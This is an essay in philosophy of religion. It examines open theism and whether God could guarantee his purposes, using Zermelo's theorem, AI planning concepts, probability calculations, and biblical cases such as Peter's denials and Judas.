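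Boyd replied on his website, ReKnew, in *What God Doesn’t Know (According to W.L.Craig)* (2010). He argues, among other things, that Craig contradicts himself. Craig has long insisted that an omniscient God knows every truth, but now he says that God, before his decision, "doesn't know the truth of statements about what he would do". Craig can easily reply that until God decides, there is no such truth to know.

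Boyd also finds it odd that certain knowledge of what God will do should threaten God's freedom when certain knowledge of what Ruth will do does not threaten hers. This is a stronger point. Molinists hold that there are truths about Ruth's choices before she exists, and that she is still free because she could act otherwise. It is not obvious why God could not be free in the same way.

But Boyd's best answer is that his God decides the responses. According to the ReKnew post, God can settle from eternity how he will respond to each possible event, if he wishes, and that is how he knows what he would do. The driver with the two bridges knows she would turn towards the south bridge if the north one were closed because she has planned to, and nobody would say that this knowledge took away her freedom. Craig's own God decides in much the same way how he would respond in any circumstances. Boyd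 and Craig differ over what God knows about creatures when he makes these decisions, but neither has to say that God discovers his responses rather than deciding them.

God might keep the power to change his mind after he has decided, so his plan need not bind him. A human planner often has good reason to depart from her plan because something happens that she did not think of. A God who has considered every possibility would never have such a reason, since he would not learn anything that made a change wise.

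Boyd bases God's advance decisions on his eternal and unchanging character and wisdom. If that character allows only one response to each event, God's responses are certain, but he lacks libertarian freedom in making them because he could not respond otherwise. If it allows several, he chooses among them. Boyd accepts that God may also leave some of his responses undecided for as long as he likes. Waiting would preserve more of his freedom in the meantime, but it could use up more of his resources if they are limited. A planner who has not decided whether to hide the refugee or smuggle her across the border has to prepare for both on every road.

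## What it takes to guarantee a result against any choice

Boyd's chess master has a reply ready for every move, but to be "certain of victory" she also needs a position from which she can force a win, and in some positions neither player can. In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out what allows a player to force a win from a given position.

### Zermelo's theorem

A player can force a result if they have a strategy that guarantees it. According to Zermelo's theorem, as stated for chess in *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016), either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force at least a draw.

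The usual proof works backwards from the end of the game. Every game of chess ends, because play stops automatically in a draw after seventy-five moves on each side without a capture or a pawn move. So we can label each final position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. When White is about to make the last move, we label the position a win for White if at least one of her moves wins, a win for Black if all of them lose, and a draw otherwise, since a draw is then the best she can get. The open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015) sets out these three cases, which work the same way for Black with the colours exchanged. By going back one move at a time, we eventually give the opening position one of the three labels. We don't know which, because nobody has been able to carry out the labelling.

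Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated Zermelo's paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that he did not work backwards, although many textbooks credit him with this proof. He wanted to define a winning position mathematically, without psychological notions such as the "perfect player". His definition uses groups of possible games that continue from a given position. White can force a win within, say, twenty moves if there is a group in which White wins every game in that time and, wherever Black could have moved differently in one of these games, the group also includes a game in which he does.

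A group like that is a complete contingency plan, since it has a winning continuation for everything Black might do. If no such group exists, however many moves are allowed, White may still be able to put off losing forever, which counts as a draw. If she can't, Black can force a win. Zermelo left open which of these is true of the starting position, and remarked that if anyone found out, chess would lose the character of a game.

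He assumed that there are two players with opposed interests, no dice and a finite number of positions. The last assumption is unnecessary. In the late 1920s the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár proved similar results for games in which a player may have infinitely many possible moves, and *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) extends the three-way theorem to such games as long as no line of play goes on forever. This helps Richard Creel, whose God has to be ready for infinitely many degrees of anger, because it shows that an infinite range of human choices does not by itself rule out a guarantee.

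### Checkers, Othello and chess

Computer scientists have carried out the labelling for some simpler games. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers (draughts) is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 500 billion billion possible positions, and the project began in 1989. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. Then they searched forwards from the opening, following only the lines that mattered for the proof, until these lines reached positions whose results they had already computed.

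Their program can now get at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. It cannot guarantee a win, because the opponent also has a strategy that never loses. If the opponent blunders, the stored proof may not show how to take advantage, because proving that one can always draw does not require that information.

Schaeffer and his colleagues also distinguish knowing the result of perfect play from knowing how to achieve it. In Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, the first player can force a win, but on large boards nobody knows how. Boyd's appeal to unlimited intelligence helps the planner here, because a winning strategy exists and is just too complex for us to find.

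In 2023 Takizawa's *Othello is Solved* announced a computer proof that Othello is also a draw. Othello has about 10<sup>28</sup> positions. Chess has between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> and is far from being solved. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and tables computed backwards from checkmate give the result of every position with up to seven, counting the kings. The chess website Lichess, in *Op1*, describes a recent addition that fills 63 tebibytes and covers eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's way to promotion. These make up about 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions, and full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

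Nobody knows whether either player in chess can force a win from the start. Programs that beat every human champion do not settle this, because they choose moves by estimating which positions are good, and an estimate can be wrong. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as checkers is, William James's expert cannot have the certainty of winning that James gives him, because a lucky novice who always found the best move would draw even with an infinitely intelligent expert.

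### The guide and the walker

A much smaller game can be solved by hand. Suppose a mountain guide wants a walker to reach a hut called Good. At some places the guide decides where they go next, and at others the walker chooses and the guide cannot overrule him.

- At the start, S, the guide can lead the walker to X, Y or Z.
- At X, the walker chooses between a path to Good and a path to R. From R, the guide can only lead him back to X.
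- At Y, the walker chooses between a path to Good and a path to Lost, a ravine from which nobody can get out.
- At Z, the walker chooses between P and Q. From either of them, the guide can lead him to Good.

Kalmár's description of winning positions lets us work out where the guide can guarantee success. Good is a winning position. A place where the guide decides is winning if at least one of her moves leads to a winning position, while a place where the walker decides is winning only if all of his moves do.

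The winning set starts with Good alone. The guide can lead the walker straight to Good from P and from Q, so we add both. The walker's only choices at Z are P and Q, so we add Z next. The guide can lead him from S to Z, so we add S as well.

Y never joins, because the walker can take a path from there to Lost. X could join only after R, since the walker may choose R. But the guide's only move from R is back to X, so R could join only after X. Neither joins, and the calculation stops with Good, P, Q, Z and S. From S, the guide can therefore guarantee that the walker reaches the hut, but only by taking him to Z. That one move is enough to make S a winning position, even though going to X or Y would lose the guarantee.

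Kalmár defines the winning positions as the smallest set that obeys the rules, which excludes X and R. A larger set containing both would also obey the rules, since the guide could go from R to a position in the set and both of the walker's paths from X would lead to one. But the walker could keep moving between X and R for ever without leaving that set, and he would never reach the hut.

### Plans that succeed, plans that can try again and plans that may succeed

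Researchers in AI planning write programs that work out what a machine should do. They face the same problem when an action can have more than one result, such as when a robot tries to pick up a block but may drop it. They treat the different results much as we have treated the walker's choices, and they distinguish three kinds of plan that match the guide's three routes.

The route through Z is a strong plan, which Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso define in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking* as one that is guaranteed to achieve the goal whichever results occur. The route through Y is a weak plan, which has a chance of success but no guarantee.

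The route through X is a strong cyclic plan, meaning that it always has a possibility of finishing and that, if it finishes, it has achieved the goal (Pistore and Roveri 2003, *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*). However often the walker chooses R, he can still reach the hut and can never end up in the ravine, but he may never arrive.

Planning researchers often accept a strong cyclic plan as good enough because they assume fairness, which *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) states as the assumption that if an action is applied infinitely often, each of its possible effects occurs infinitely often. This is reasonable for a robot with a slippery gripper, which will eventually pick up the block, but much less reasonable for a person with libertarian freedom. If the walker is free to choose R each time he comes to X, he is free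 to choose it every time, and nothing in the idea of a free choice guarantees that he will eventually choose otherwise.

A defender of the route through X might appeal to probability instead. If the walker has at least a one in ten chance of taking the path to the hut on each visit to X, whatever he has done before, the chance that he is still going round after fifty visits is no more than about one in 200, and it shrinks towards zero with further visits. That would be enough for many purposes, but it is not a guarantee in the sense this debate requires.

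It also depends on whether his chance of taking the path stays above some fixed level. Suppose it is one in four on his first visit, one in nine on his second, one in sixteen on his third, and so on through the square numbers. He always has some chance of reaching the hut. But the chance that he has refused every time so far goes from 3/4 to 2/3 to 5/8, and never falls below a half, so he is as likely to walk in circles for ever as to arrive.

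The mistake is to treat the walker's spot on the mountain as the whole position. In Kalmár's work, a position has to include everything that can affect the rest of the game. If each refusal makes the walker more stubborn, then X on his tenth visit is a different position from X on his first.

In chess, the same arrangement of pieces may be winning soon after a capture but no longer winning forty moves later, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Kalmár proved that a player who can force a win can do so without any complete position appearing twice. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, shows that in chess the player can also avoid repeating any arrangement of the pieces. He gives each winning arrangement a number, which is the most moves that can have passed since the last capture or pawn move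 with the arrangement still winning. When the winner plays as he prescribes, this number rises with every move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move. Captures and pawn moves cannot be undone, so only these other moves could lead back to an earlier arrangement. Since they always raise the number, and an arrangement's number is fixed, no arrangement can recur.

A planner who can force the result she wants never has to return to the same situation to get it. A plan that relies on asking the same person repeatedly until he agrees may be very good, but it does not guarantee the result.

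If a rockfall closes the path to Z, the guide has no strong plan left and has to choose between X and Y. X looks better because the walker cannot come to harm there, although she might prefer Y if she had good reason to think he would choose well at Y and badly at X. *FONDANT* (2026) presents a program for situations like this, which can follow a strong plan where one exists and a weak plan where only a weak one exists. These "best-effort" plans always exist, whereas strong and strong cyclic plans may not.

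Boyd's argument from infinite intelligence gives God a plan of this kind, which may still fail, as the doctor's best treatment may.

### What the guide does not need to know

On the way to Z, the guide does not have to predict anything, because she can take the walker to the hut whether he goes to P or to Q. He could toss a coin, choose out of spite, or read her plan and try to upset it, and he would still arrive. Zermelo saw that a forced win does not depend on the opponent playing well, or even sensibly. Economists often predict behaviour by assuming that people pursue their own interests rationally. A planner with a winning strategy does not need that assumption, because her strategy also covers irrational choices.

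This supports the open theists, because foreknowledge or middle knowledge could only make a God in a winning position more efficient. For example, a guide who knew that the walker would choose the hut at Y could take him that way and save a step.

But with Z closed, the guide cannot make S a winning position, however intelligent she is and however long she thinks. The walker now has a strategy for never reaching the hut, which is to choose R whenever he is at X and Lost if he is at Y. He may not want to use it, or even know that he has it. A clever guide might still get him there, just as a strong chess player can win from a theoretically lost position if the opponent makes mistakes, but she would be depending on his choices.

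Finding a strong plan can take a great deal of intelligence. According to *FONDANT*, the task is EXPTIME-complete, which means roughly that in the worst cases the time a computer needs grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. No human planner could cope with a large enough problem, but an infinite mind would find a strong plan at once if one existed.

Boyd's premise therefore gives God a winning strategy if one exists. Whether one exists depends on what God and other people can do, not on how much God knows or how fast he thinks. A critic can accept everything Boyd says about God's mind and still ask whether the world is more like the mountain with Z or the mountain without it.

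### Where providence differs from chess

In Zermelo's games, whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. Providence involves billions of people, few of whom are trying to defeat God and some of whom are trying to help. A planner who wants a guarantee can still use the backward calculation by treating everyone else as a single opponent who makes all their choices. A strategy that wins against this imaginary opponent wins whatever people do, separately or together. The number of combinations is enormous, but an infinite mind could consider them all.

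If no such strategy exists, we learn only that some combination of choices would defeat the plan, which is less than we would learn in chess. That combination might require every person alive to make the worst possible choice on the same day, and it is hard to believe this would ever happen. So we cannot tell from the lack of a guarantee alone whether God's purposes are in serious danger or almost none.

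Chess players also take turns, while people often act at the same time. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) uses the game of Matching Pennies to show why this matters. Two players each put down a coin without seeing the other's. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player can beat heads with heads and tails with tails, but she has to choose before she knows which one she needs, so she has no winning strategy, and neither does her opponent.

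The same thing would happen on the mountain if the guide had to go on ahead and wait at either P or Q while the walker was choosing. She would know what to do in each case but could still be waiting in the wrong place. Middle knowledge would be useful here, as it would be when Boyd's God had time to ask only one of Anna and Ben.

Open theists can reply that God can usually wait until the walker has chosen and then act. This does not help when the right response needs years of preparation, as it did with the refugee's brother. God must then start preparing before the choice is made, like a player who puts down his coin before he sees the other one.

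God's most important advantage over a chess master is that he decides what the game is. A chess master has to accept the board and the rules, but a creator could make a mountain with Z on it and keep changing the mountain during the walk. So if no strategy wins in some imagined world, it doesn't follow that God had to create that world.

The creator's freedom to set the rules can conflict, however, with giving people real choices. If the guide could fence off the ravine at Y, Y would become a winning position, but only because the walker would have nothing left to choose there. At Z the walker does have a choice, but only about how he gets to the hut. James was content with a novice who could shape everything about the game except who won. A creator who wants people to decide more than that has to allow some choices that lead away from his goal.

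Getting the walker to the hut does not require his consent, just as checkmate does not require the opponent's. But if the guide wants him to come willingly, he has to make the final choice himself.

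## Guaranteeing that some people freely accept

Open theists say that God made the world so that people would freely enter into friendship with him, which participants in this debate call his most central purpose. Anyone who can freely accept this friendship can also refuse it. So the human race could defeat any plan God could make if everybody refused every time.

Suppose a host wants company at dinner and invites a hundred people, each of whom may decline. He can prepare an answer to every excuse, such as sending a car, changing the date or leaving nuts out of the meal. But even if he is infinitely clever, all hundred could still decline, so no plan guarantees him even one guest.

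A host could have somebody dragged to the table, but he wants guests who choose to come. On Boyd's account of freedom, God cannot force those he has made free. Boyd (2015), in *The Open Future, Free Will and Divine Assurance*, holds that free will is irrevocable. If God has given someone the capacity to go either of two ways, he cannot stop her from going one of them, because that would show that he had never given her the capacity. Boyd thinks revoking free will is as impossible as making a round triangle. *Neo-Molinism and the Infinite Intelligence of God* adds that each person's eternal destiny might go either way, and that a loving choice would be impossible without this openness.

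The "assurance" in the title of Boyd's 2015 article does not solve this problem. Boyd argues that God has a good purpose ready to bring to any event, however evil, so that everything happens "with" a purpose even if it does not happen "for" one. God could therefore have a good purpose ready if everyone refused, but that does not ensure that anyone accepts.

### Certain of a people but not of its members

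Boyd stated the objection himself in *Satan and the Problem of Evil*. In the version on his website ReKnew, *Does the Open View Undermine God's Sovereignty?* (2015), the objection is that if any individual can opt out of God's plan, then every individual conceivably could, and the whole plan could fail. He replies there that sovereignty doesn't require God to control everything, and he admires a leader secure enough not to coerce anyone. He may be right about that, but such a leader can still fail.

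Boyd answers more directly a few pages later in the same book. According to ReKnew's *The Open View and Predestination*, which adapts the passage, God can be certain that he will have a people without being certain who will belong to it. Boyd gives two reasons. First, sociologists, advertisers and insurance companies accurately predict how large groups will behave, though not what any one member will do. God designed human nature and knows it far better than they do, so he could foresee that some "percentage range" of people would accept him. Second, God knows that he will never give up. Even if whole generations rebelled, he would do whatever was needed for as long as necessary.

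Boyd (2014), in *Predestination*, explains predestination in much the same way. He says that God decided beforehand what would happen to all who chose to be "in Christ", but not whether any particular person would choose it. He compares God to a teacher who decides in advance that whoever enrols in a class will have to watch a boring documentary. The comparison explains how God could settle the fate of a group without picking its members, but the teacher's decision would stand even if nobody enrolled.

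Calvinists reject this division between the group and its members. Ligonier Ministries (2011), a Calvinist teaching organisation, argues that because individuals make up groups, God could not have been certain of saving a people unless he had also chosen the persons in it. This does not follow. The organiser of a raffle can be certain that someone will win without having chosen the winner, because one ticket must win even though any particular ticket may lose.

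The raffle also shows a gap in the objection Boyd raises against himself, because "each might refuse" does not by itself imply "all might refuse". But the organiser is certain that some ticket will win because he will keep drawing until one does. Boyd needs something that similarly guarantees that some people will freely accept.

### The last guest to reply

In *Closing the Door on Limited-Risk Open Theism* (2014), Johannes Grössl and Leigh Vicens argue that nothing could guarantee that some people will accept and still leave their choices free. They call Boyd's view "limited-risk" because it holds that God could guarantee, at creation, at least his most central purpose, while still risking particular evils along the way. They argue that this guarantee requires free human decisions to be "statistically determined" within certain percentage ranges, which open theists must reject because they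 believe in libertarian freedom.

The conflict is clearest if the host's guests reply one at a time. Suppose he has a guarantee that at least one of the hundred will come, and everyone but Ruth has declined. If she has libertarian freedom, she can decline even with everything before her choice the same, including the 99 refusals and whatever the guarantee rests on. But if she can decline, the host had no guarantee. This conflict doesn't arise in a raffle, where the last ticket in the drum has to win, because tickets don't make choices.

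Perhaps the other 99 could never all have declined, so Ruth would never be in this position. In that case, the guarantee took away someone's power to decline before her turn. Anyone who rules out universal refusal must accept that, if people kept refusing, someone would eventually face the choice and be unable to refuse.

A fixed percentage range would have an even odder consequence. If God had settled that between five and fifteen guests in every hundred would accept, then after the fifteenth acceptance everyone else would have to refuse, including people who wanted to come. Boyd would surely not want that. He could drop the upper limit, since he needs only the lower one, but even a lower limit of one raises the problem with Ruth again.

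A defender of the guarantee might suppose instead that all hundred guests decide at the same instant. Then there are no earlier refusals to hold fixed, and each guest might be able to decline given everything that came before, even though all of them together could not. This is technically consistent with libertarian freedom. But people do not all decide about God at the same instant, and even if they did, something would have to stop the guests from all declining when each of them is able to. It could hardly be God who stops them if their freedom is irrevocable.

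Boyd's own logic also counts against the guarantee. He still holds in the 2015 article that "It will certainly happen" is false whenever "It might not happen" is true. If each person might refuse whatever the others do, then it might happen that nobody accepts. By Boyd's rule, "God will certainly have a people" is then false for the same reason that "Ruth will certainly answer the telephone" is false.

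Boyd is right about sociologists and insurers, but the point supports a claim weaker than a guarantee. Suppose each guest has a one in ten chance of accepting, independently of the rest. With a hundred invitations, the host should expect about ten guests, and the chance of getting between four and sixteen is about 97 per cent. With 10,000 invitations, the chance that between 9.4 and 10.6 per cent will accept is about 96 per cent. The likely range, as a percentage of those invited, narrows as the group grows, although no individual becomes easier to predict. But the result is only likely to fall within that range, and insurers keep reserves for the years when it doesn't.

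Some of the regularity in how groups behave may also come from actions that are not free. Grössl, in a 2025 return to the question, cites later work by Vicens that suggests even God could have statistical foreknowledge only of what people do from formed habits. Boyd could reply that people are responsible for such actions if they freely formed the habits. But then God needs a guarantee that enough people will form good habits, even though each of them is free to form bad ones.

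### Possible but very unlikely

Other open theists do without the guarantee. Grössl and Vicens call their view high-risk open theism. The name is misleading, because a view counts as high-risk if it allows any possibility, however small, that everyone will refuse God's friendship.

William Hasker is usually placed in this camp, although he does not fully commit to it. In *Providence, Evil and the Openness of God* (2004), he says that even if we admit that God could fail, the chance is small enough to neglect. Richard Rice rejects Boyd's guarantee in *The Future of Open Theism* (2020) and calls failure theoretically possible but practically remote. Yet he also writes there of "the guaranteed fulfilment of God's purposes". These claims conflict if "guaranteed" means that the result follows whatever people choose.

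The high-risk view is consistent with libertarian freedom, and it can make failure look extremely unlikely. If each person independently refuses with probability 0.9, the probability that all *n* people refuse is 0.9 to the power *n*. For a hundred people, this is about 0.00003, or one in 38,000. For a thousand, it has 45 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

These figures depend heavily on the guests' choices being independent of one another. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that something turns every guest away at once, such as a rumour that the host poisons people. The chance that nobody comes is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which never falls below 1 per cent, however many people he invites.

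| People invited | Chance that all refuse, if independent | Chance that all refuse, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | practically nil | 1% |
| 8 billion | practically nil | 1% |

The 1 per cent is only an illustration. If the chance of a common cause is one in a million, the risk never falls below one in a million, however many people there are, and many would be content to ignore a risk that small. But an open theist cannot show that the risk is negligible by citing the size of the human race. They have to argue that a common cause that would turn everyone away is very unlikely, whether it is a persuasive lie, a culture in which the idea of God has become repulsive, or a tyrant who controls what everybody hears.

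Boyd's own example suggests that people do turn away together. He recalls that in Exodus the Israelites rebelled so badly that God was ready to destroy them all and start again with Moses, until Moses talked him out of it. ReKnew suggests that this surprised God because such obstinacy was so improbable, and remarks that with free agents "sometimes the improbable comes to pass". The story does show, as Boyd intends, that God can carry on after a rebellion. But a rebellion on this scale would have been almost incredible if thousands of people had been deciding independently, so it is much more likely that they influenced one another. The story is therefore poor evidence for the statistical prediction that Boyd relies on elsewhere in the same passage.

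An open theist can answer that God would see a common cause coming and act against it, and that he can arrange the world to make one less likely. This leaves open how much he can do without overriding people's freedom. Grössl himself thinks that God can minimise the risks of creation but not eliminate them.

Middle knowledge would help with part of the problem. If Molina's God knew that everyone he could create would refuse him, he could decide not to create anyone, whereas Boyd's God has to create people before he can find out. But even Molina's God could not guarantee that some possible person would accept. Grössl, crediting an anonymous reviewer, notes that God does not determine how many people would accept salvation in the worlds available to him. If everyone refuses in all of those worlds, he can only avoid creating them.

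### Unlimited further chances

Boyd's other reason for confidence is that God will keep trying for as long as it takes. The philosophers John Kronen and Eric Reitan appeal to unlimited further chances in *God's Final Victory* (2011) to support the larger claim that God will eventually save everyone.

Some mathematics supports the appeal. As with the walker at X, if a person's chance of accepting each offer never falls below some fixed level above zero, the chance that she is still refusing shrinks towards zero as the offers continue, so the probability that she refuses for ever is zero. The same holds if God makes each offer to a new person and the supply of people never ends.

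Yet an event with probability zero can be possible when there are infinitely many trials. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability of tails every time is zero. But every other endless sequence of heads and tails also has probability zero, and the coin will produce one of these sequences. Endless refusal is possible in the same way, since nothing prevents the next refusal.

The difference hardly matters for most purposes, since a believer who is untroubled by a risk of one in a million has no reason to worry about a risk of zero. But it does matter for limited-risk open theism, which holds that God's most central purpose cannot fail. God never has to admit defeat, because he can always make another offer, but his persistence does not ensure that anyone ever accepts. In the same way, the mountain guide's endless returns to X did not ensure that the walker reached the hut.

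A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the chance of acceptance never falls below some fixed level. The walker's shrinking chances, which fell as 1/(*t* + 1)² on visit *t*, could leave him going round for ever, and a little algebra shows why. If the person's chances of accepting shrink in the same way, her chance of refusing on try *t*, having refused every time before, is

1 − 1/(*t* + 1)² = [*t*/(*t* + 1)] × [(*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1)].

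To find the chance that she refuses on all of the first *n* tries, we multiply these together. The first fractions give 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which cancels down to 1/(*n* + 1). The other fractions give 3/2 × 4/3 × 5/4 and so on, which cancels down to (*n* + 2)/2. The chance of *n* refusals in a row is therefore

(*n* + 2) / [2(*n* + 1)].

As *n* grows, this approaches one half.

The appeal can work even if the chances do not stay above a fixed level, as long as they do not shrink too fast. If her chance of accepting on try *t* is 1/(*t* + 1) (a half, then a third, then a quarter), the probability that she has refused all *n* times is 1/(*n* + 1), which goes to zero. The general rule is that endless refusal has probability zero if the chances on successive tries add up to infinity, and a positive probability if they add up to a finite number (provided that no single chance is a certainty).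 An open theist who relies on further opportunities therefore has to say how quickly people harden.

Some open theists give reasons to expect hardening. Grössl quotes Clark Pinnock, a leading open theist, who thought that our ability to choose may diminish as choices become habits and habits become character. If someone's character finally leaves her unable to accept, her chance of accepting any later offer is zero. Offers to new people may do better, since a child has not yet hardened herself. But Grössl points out that bad influences can grow over many generations, so later generations may not start with the same chances as earlier ones.

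Someone who shares Kronen and Reitan's hope could say that God keeps everyone's chance of accepting from falling too low. He might clear up misunderstandings or heal injuries that make it hard for a person to trust anybody, and neither seems to threaten her freedom. But if she understands the offer perfectly well and has freely made herself into someone who will not take it, God could restore her chance only by undoing what she has made of herself. Boyd can hardly allow that if free will is irrevocable, though others might think it a kindness.

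### One friend or as many as possible

Even if God could rule out universal refusal, he would have guaranteed only that at least one person accepts. Boyd speaks of a people, which requires more than one. If a host invites a hundred guests and each has a one in ten chance of accepting, he can be almost certain that at least one will. But his chance of getting at least ten is only about 55 per cent, and his chance of getting at least twenty is about one in 500.

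Some more ambitious accounts of God's most central purpose say that he wants friendship with as many people as possible. This could mean everyone, in which case a single lasting refusal would defeat the purpose. It could also mean as many as are willing. God can guarantee that, but only because the purpose would be achieved even if nobody were willing and he had no friends at all.

*Neo-Molinism and the Infinite Intelligence of God* has the same ambiguity. In it, Boyd describes providential control as God's ability to ensure that his aims are "maximally realized", given that people are free. The host who eats alone has also maximally realized his aims in this sense, if he did everything he could to get people to come.

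## Plans that depend on particular people

In many biblical stories, God's plans seem to need a particular person. A host can replace a guest who declines if he just wants ten people there, but not if he wants his brother. Critics of open theism argue that God could have counted on these particular people only by foreknowing their choices. Boyd replies in *God of the Possible* and in a series of short answers on his website.

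### Peter's three denials

At the last supper, Jesus tells his disciple Peter that Peter will deny him three times that night, before the cock crows, and Peter does. Defenders of complete foreknowledge probably quote this verse against open theism more than any other, according to ReKnew's *How do you respond to Matthew 26:36?* (2008). Boyd explains it there as part prediction and part arrangement.

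The prediction concerns Peter's character. Boyd thinks that Peter's own free decisions over the years had made him a man who was certain to act like a coward in some circumstances. God foresaw this because he knew Peter's character perfectly, and anyone else with that knowledge could have foreseen it too.

Somebody had to recognise Peter and question him three times before morning, and God could arrange this. Boyd thinks it took little or no intervention, because Jesus and his disciples had been public figures for some time. The cock's crow just meant daybreak, although God may have made a cock crow straight after the third denial to emphasise the point.

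Earlier that night, however, Peter had cut off the ear of the high priest's slave, which was not cowardly. Boyd answers that Jesus was still beside him then. In his view, Peter expected the messiah to free the Jews from the Romans by force, and lost hope when the authorities took Jesus away.

Boyd accepts that Peter was not free to do otherwise by the time people asked whether he knew Jesus. He still holds Peter responsible, as he would hold Ruth responsible for answering the telephone if she had freely become someone who always answers. Peter's own earlier choices had formed the character that made his denials certain that night, so God could rely on them without overriding his freedom. God could not have promised them at the creation, because Peter might have grown braver in earlier years, and then Jesus would have had no denials to predict.

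In SharperIron's *An Evaluation of the "Open View" of God*, a critic objects that Jesus predicted exactly three denials. The number is less of a problem for Boyd's explanation than it looks. If Peter is bound to deny Jesus whenever anyone asks, the number of denials before cockcrow depends on how many people ask by then. A God who controls the cock can make it crow after the third denial, so a fourth wouldn't count. He also needs at least three questions, and any bystander may be free to keep quiet. Boyd's explanation therefore requires Peter in particular, who can no longer choose otherwise, but almost anyone in the crowd could ask the questions.

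The same critic says that a God who arranges events so skilfully does not fit the rest of Boyd's book, in which God gets frustrated and regrets his decisions. But God could rely on people whose characters have settled and still be disappointed by others.

Boyd says that God arranged Peter's denials to teach him what love is, and he links them to the passage where the risen Jesus asks Peter three times, "Do you love me?" Peter's settled character could guarantee that he would fail, but not that he would learn from it. If his response was free, he might have gone home in shame and stayed there.

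Arminians, Protestants who accept both libertarian freedom and complete foreknowledge, have a different objection. The Society of Evangelical Arminians' *God's Foreknowledge* cites Jesus's statement at his arrest that he could call on angels to rescue him but that the scriptures must be fulfilled. If Jesus had the power to do otherwise even though his choice had been foretold, Peter might have had it too. Boyd could answer that Jesus had the power but that his character ruled out using it. Boyd would then have to say that Jesus was no more free to escape his death than Peter was to admit knowing him.

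### The crucifixion and Judas

In the book of Acts, Peter tells a crowd that Jesus's death followed God's "definite plan and foreknowledge". Boyd agrees that God settled the event in advance, but he denies that God settled who would carry it out, and he thinks God may also have left the exact means and time open (ReKnew, *How do you respond to Acts 2:23 and 4:28?*, 2008). In Boyd's view, God waited until conditions were right and then sent his Son, knowing that somebody would crucify him. God needed to know only that Satan would stupidly see a chance to kill Jesus, and that enough people had opened themselves to Satan's influence by their own choices. Boyd again compares God to an insurer, who need not know which drivers will crash (ReKnew, *How do you respond to Acts 2:23?*, 2008).

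Judas, the disciple who betrayed Jesus to the authorities, looks like an exception, since Jesus calls him "destined to be lost". In ReKnew's *How do you respond to John 13:18–19; 17:12?* (2008), Boyd points out that the verse does not specify when this became Judas's destiny. He thinks Judas freely and irrevocably turned against God, and God then used his wickedness. Another verse may mean that Jesus knew early on who would betray him, but Boyd says on ReKnew (2008) that this would require only perfect knowledge of the person's present motives.

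Boyd does not think that Judas had to be the traitor, or even that there had to be one. Jesus says that the betrayal fulfils a line in Psalm 41 about a friend who turns on the speaker. But the psalmist is complaining about his own friend, not predicting anything. Just before this line, he complains that people say he will die of a vile disease. Nobody said that about Jesus, and nobody worries that that complaint went unfulfilled. Boyd takes "fulfil" to mean that the betrayal is the supreme example of something the psalm describes.

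In one of his letters to Sanders in Christianity Today, Hall called Sanders's reading of the Judas story strained. He pointed to Matthew's statement that the purchase of a field with Judas's money fulfilled a prophecy of Jeremiah from hundreds of years before. Sanders replies in Sanders and Hall that the passages Matthew draws on are not predictions either, and that Judas had already made his agreement with the authorities when Jesus announced the betrayal.

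If Judas was replaceable, he could have stayed loyal without putting the crucifixion at risk, because the authorities could have paid another informer or followed Jesus themselves. Pontius Pilate, the Roman governor who ordered the execution, is harder to replace. There was only one governor at a time, and group statistics, such as an insurer's figures for thousands of drivers, are little help in predicting what one official will do. If Pilate had refused, a mob might have stoned Jesus, but that would not have been a crucifixion. A more exact promise can be kept in fewer ways, as when Geach's chess master announces the square on which he will give checkmate.

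Boyd can reply that God waited until the governor, the priests and enough of the crowd had developed the characters the plan required. The crucifixion would then have been certain from that point on, and God would have overridden nobody's freedom. Boyd leaves open whether God settled the event before creation or at some point in history, but this reply supports only the second possibility. Before those characters formed, people could have chosen so well that no generation ever had enough people prepared to kill Jesus, although people that good might hardly have needed the plan.

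### Announcing what one intends to do

Bruce Ware, whose worry about a guessing God prompted Boyd's argument from infinite intelligence, thinks biblical prediction in general counts against open theism. In the book of Isaiah, God sets himself apart from idols by declaring events before they happen. Ware (2002), in *Defining Evangelicalism's Boundaries Theologically*, concludes that open theists risk presenting as God the kind of god that Isaiah calls false.

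Boyd (2002), in *Christian Love and Academic Dialogue*, replies that God is announcing what he himself will do. In one of these passages, God says, "I will fulfill my intention." On Boyd's reading, God declares his plans beforehand so that nobody can give an idol the credit, and the passages contrast God's ability to act with the idols' inability to do so.

In *God Knows?*, a review of *God of the Possible*, Beckwith (2000) argues that this is contradictory because, if God knows some of his own future free actions, then future free actions are knowable after all. But God can know these actions by having decided on them, as the driver knows which way she will turn at a closed bridge. She can't learn from her decision what the road crew will do.

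Boyd's reply works best for things that God does alone. In these chapters, God intends to free Israel from captivity in Babylon, which would ordinarily require a ruler willing to let the captives go. Without one, God would need another way to free them. Sanders (2001), who shares Boyd's view, admits in *A Tale of Two Providences* that several biblical prophecies are hard for open theists to explain and need more work.

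### A willing person at every stage

Suppose a letter has to cross *n* valleys, and a new volunteer has to carry it across each one. The sender can ask each valley's *k* people in turn, and each person is as likely to refuse as to agree, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone in a given valley refuses is 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that the letter arrives is (1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>.

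| People in each valley | Chance of crossing 5 valleys | Chance of crossing 40 valleys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | practically nil |
| 3 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 96% |
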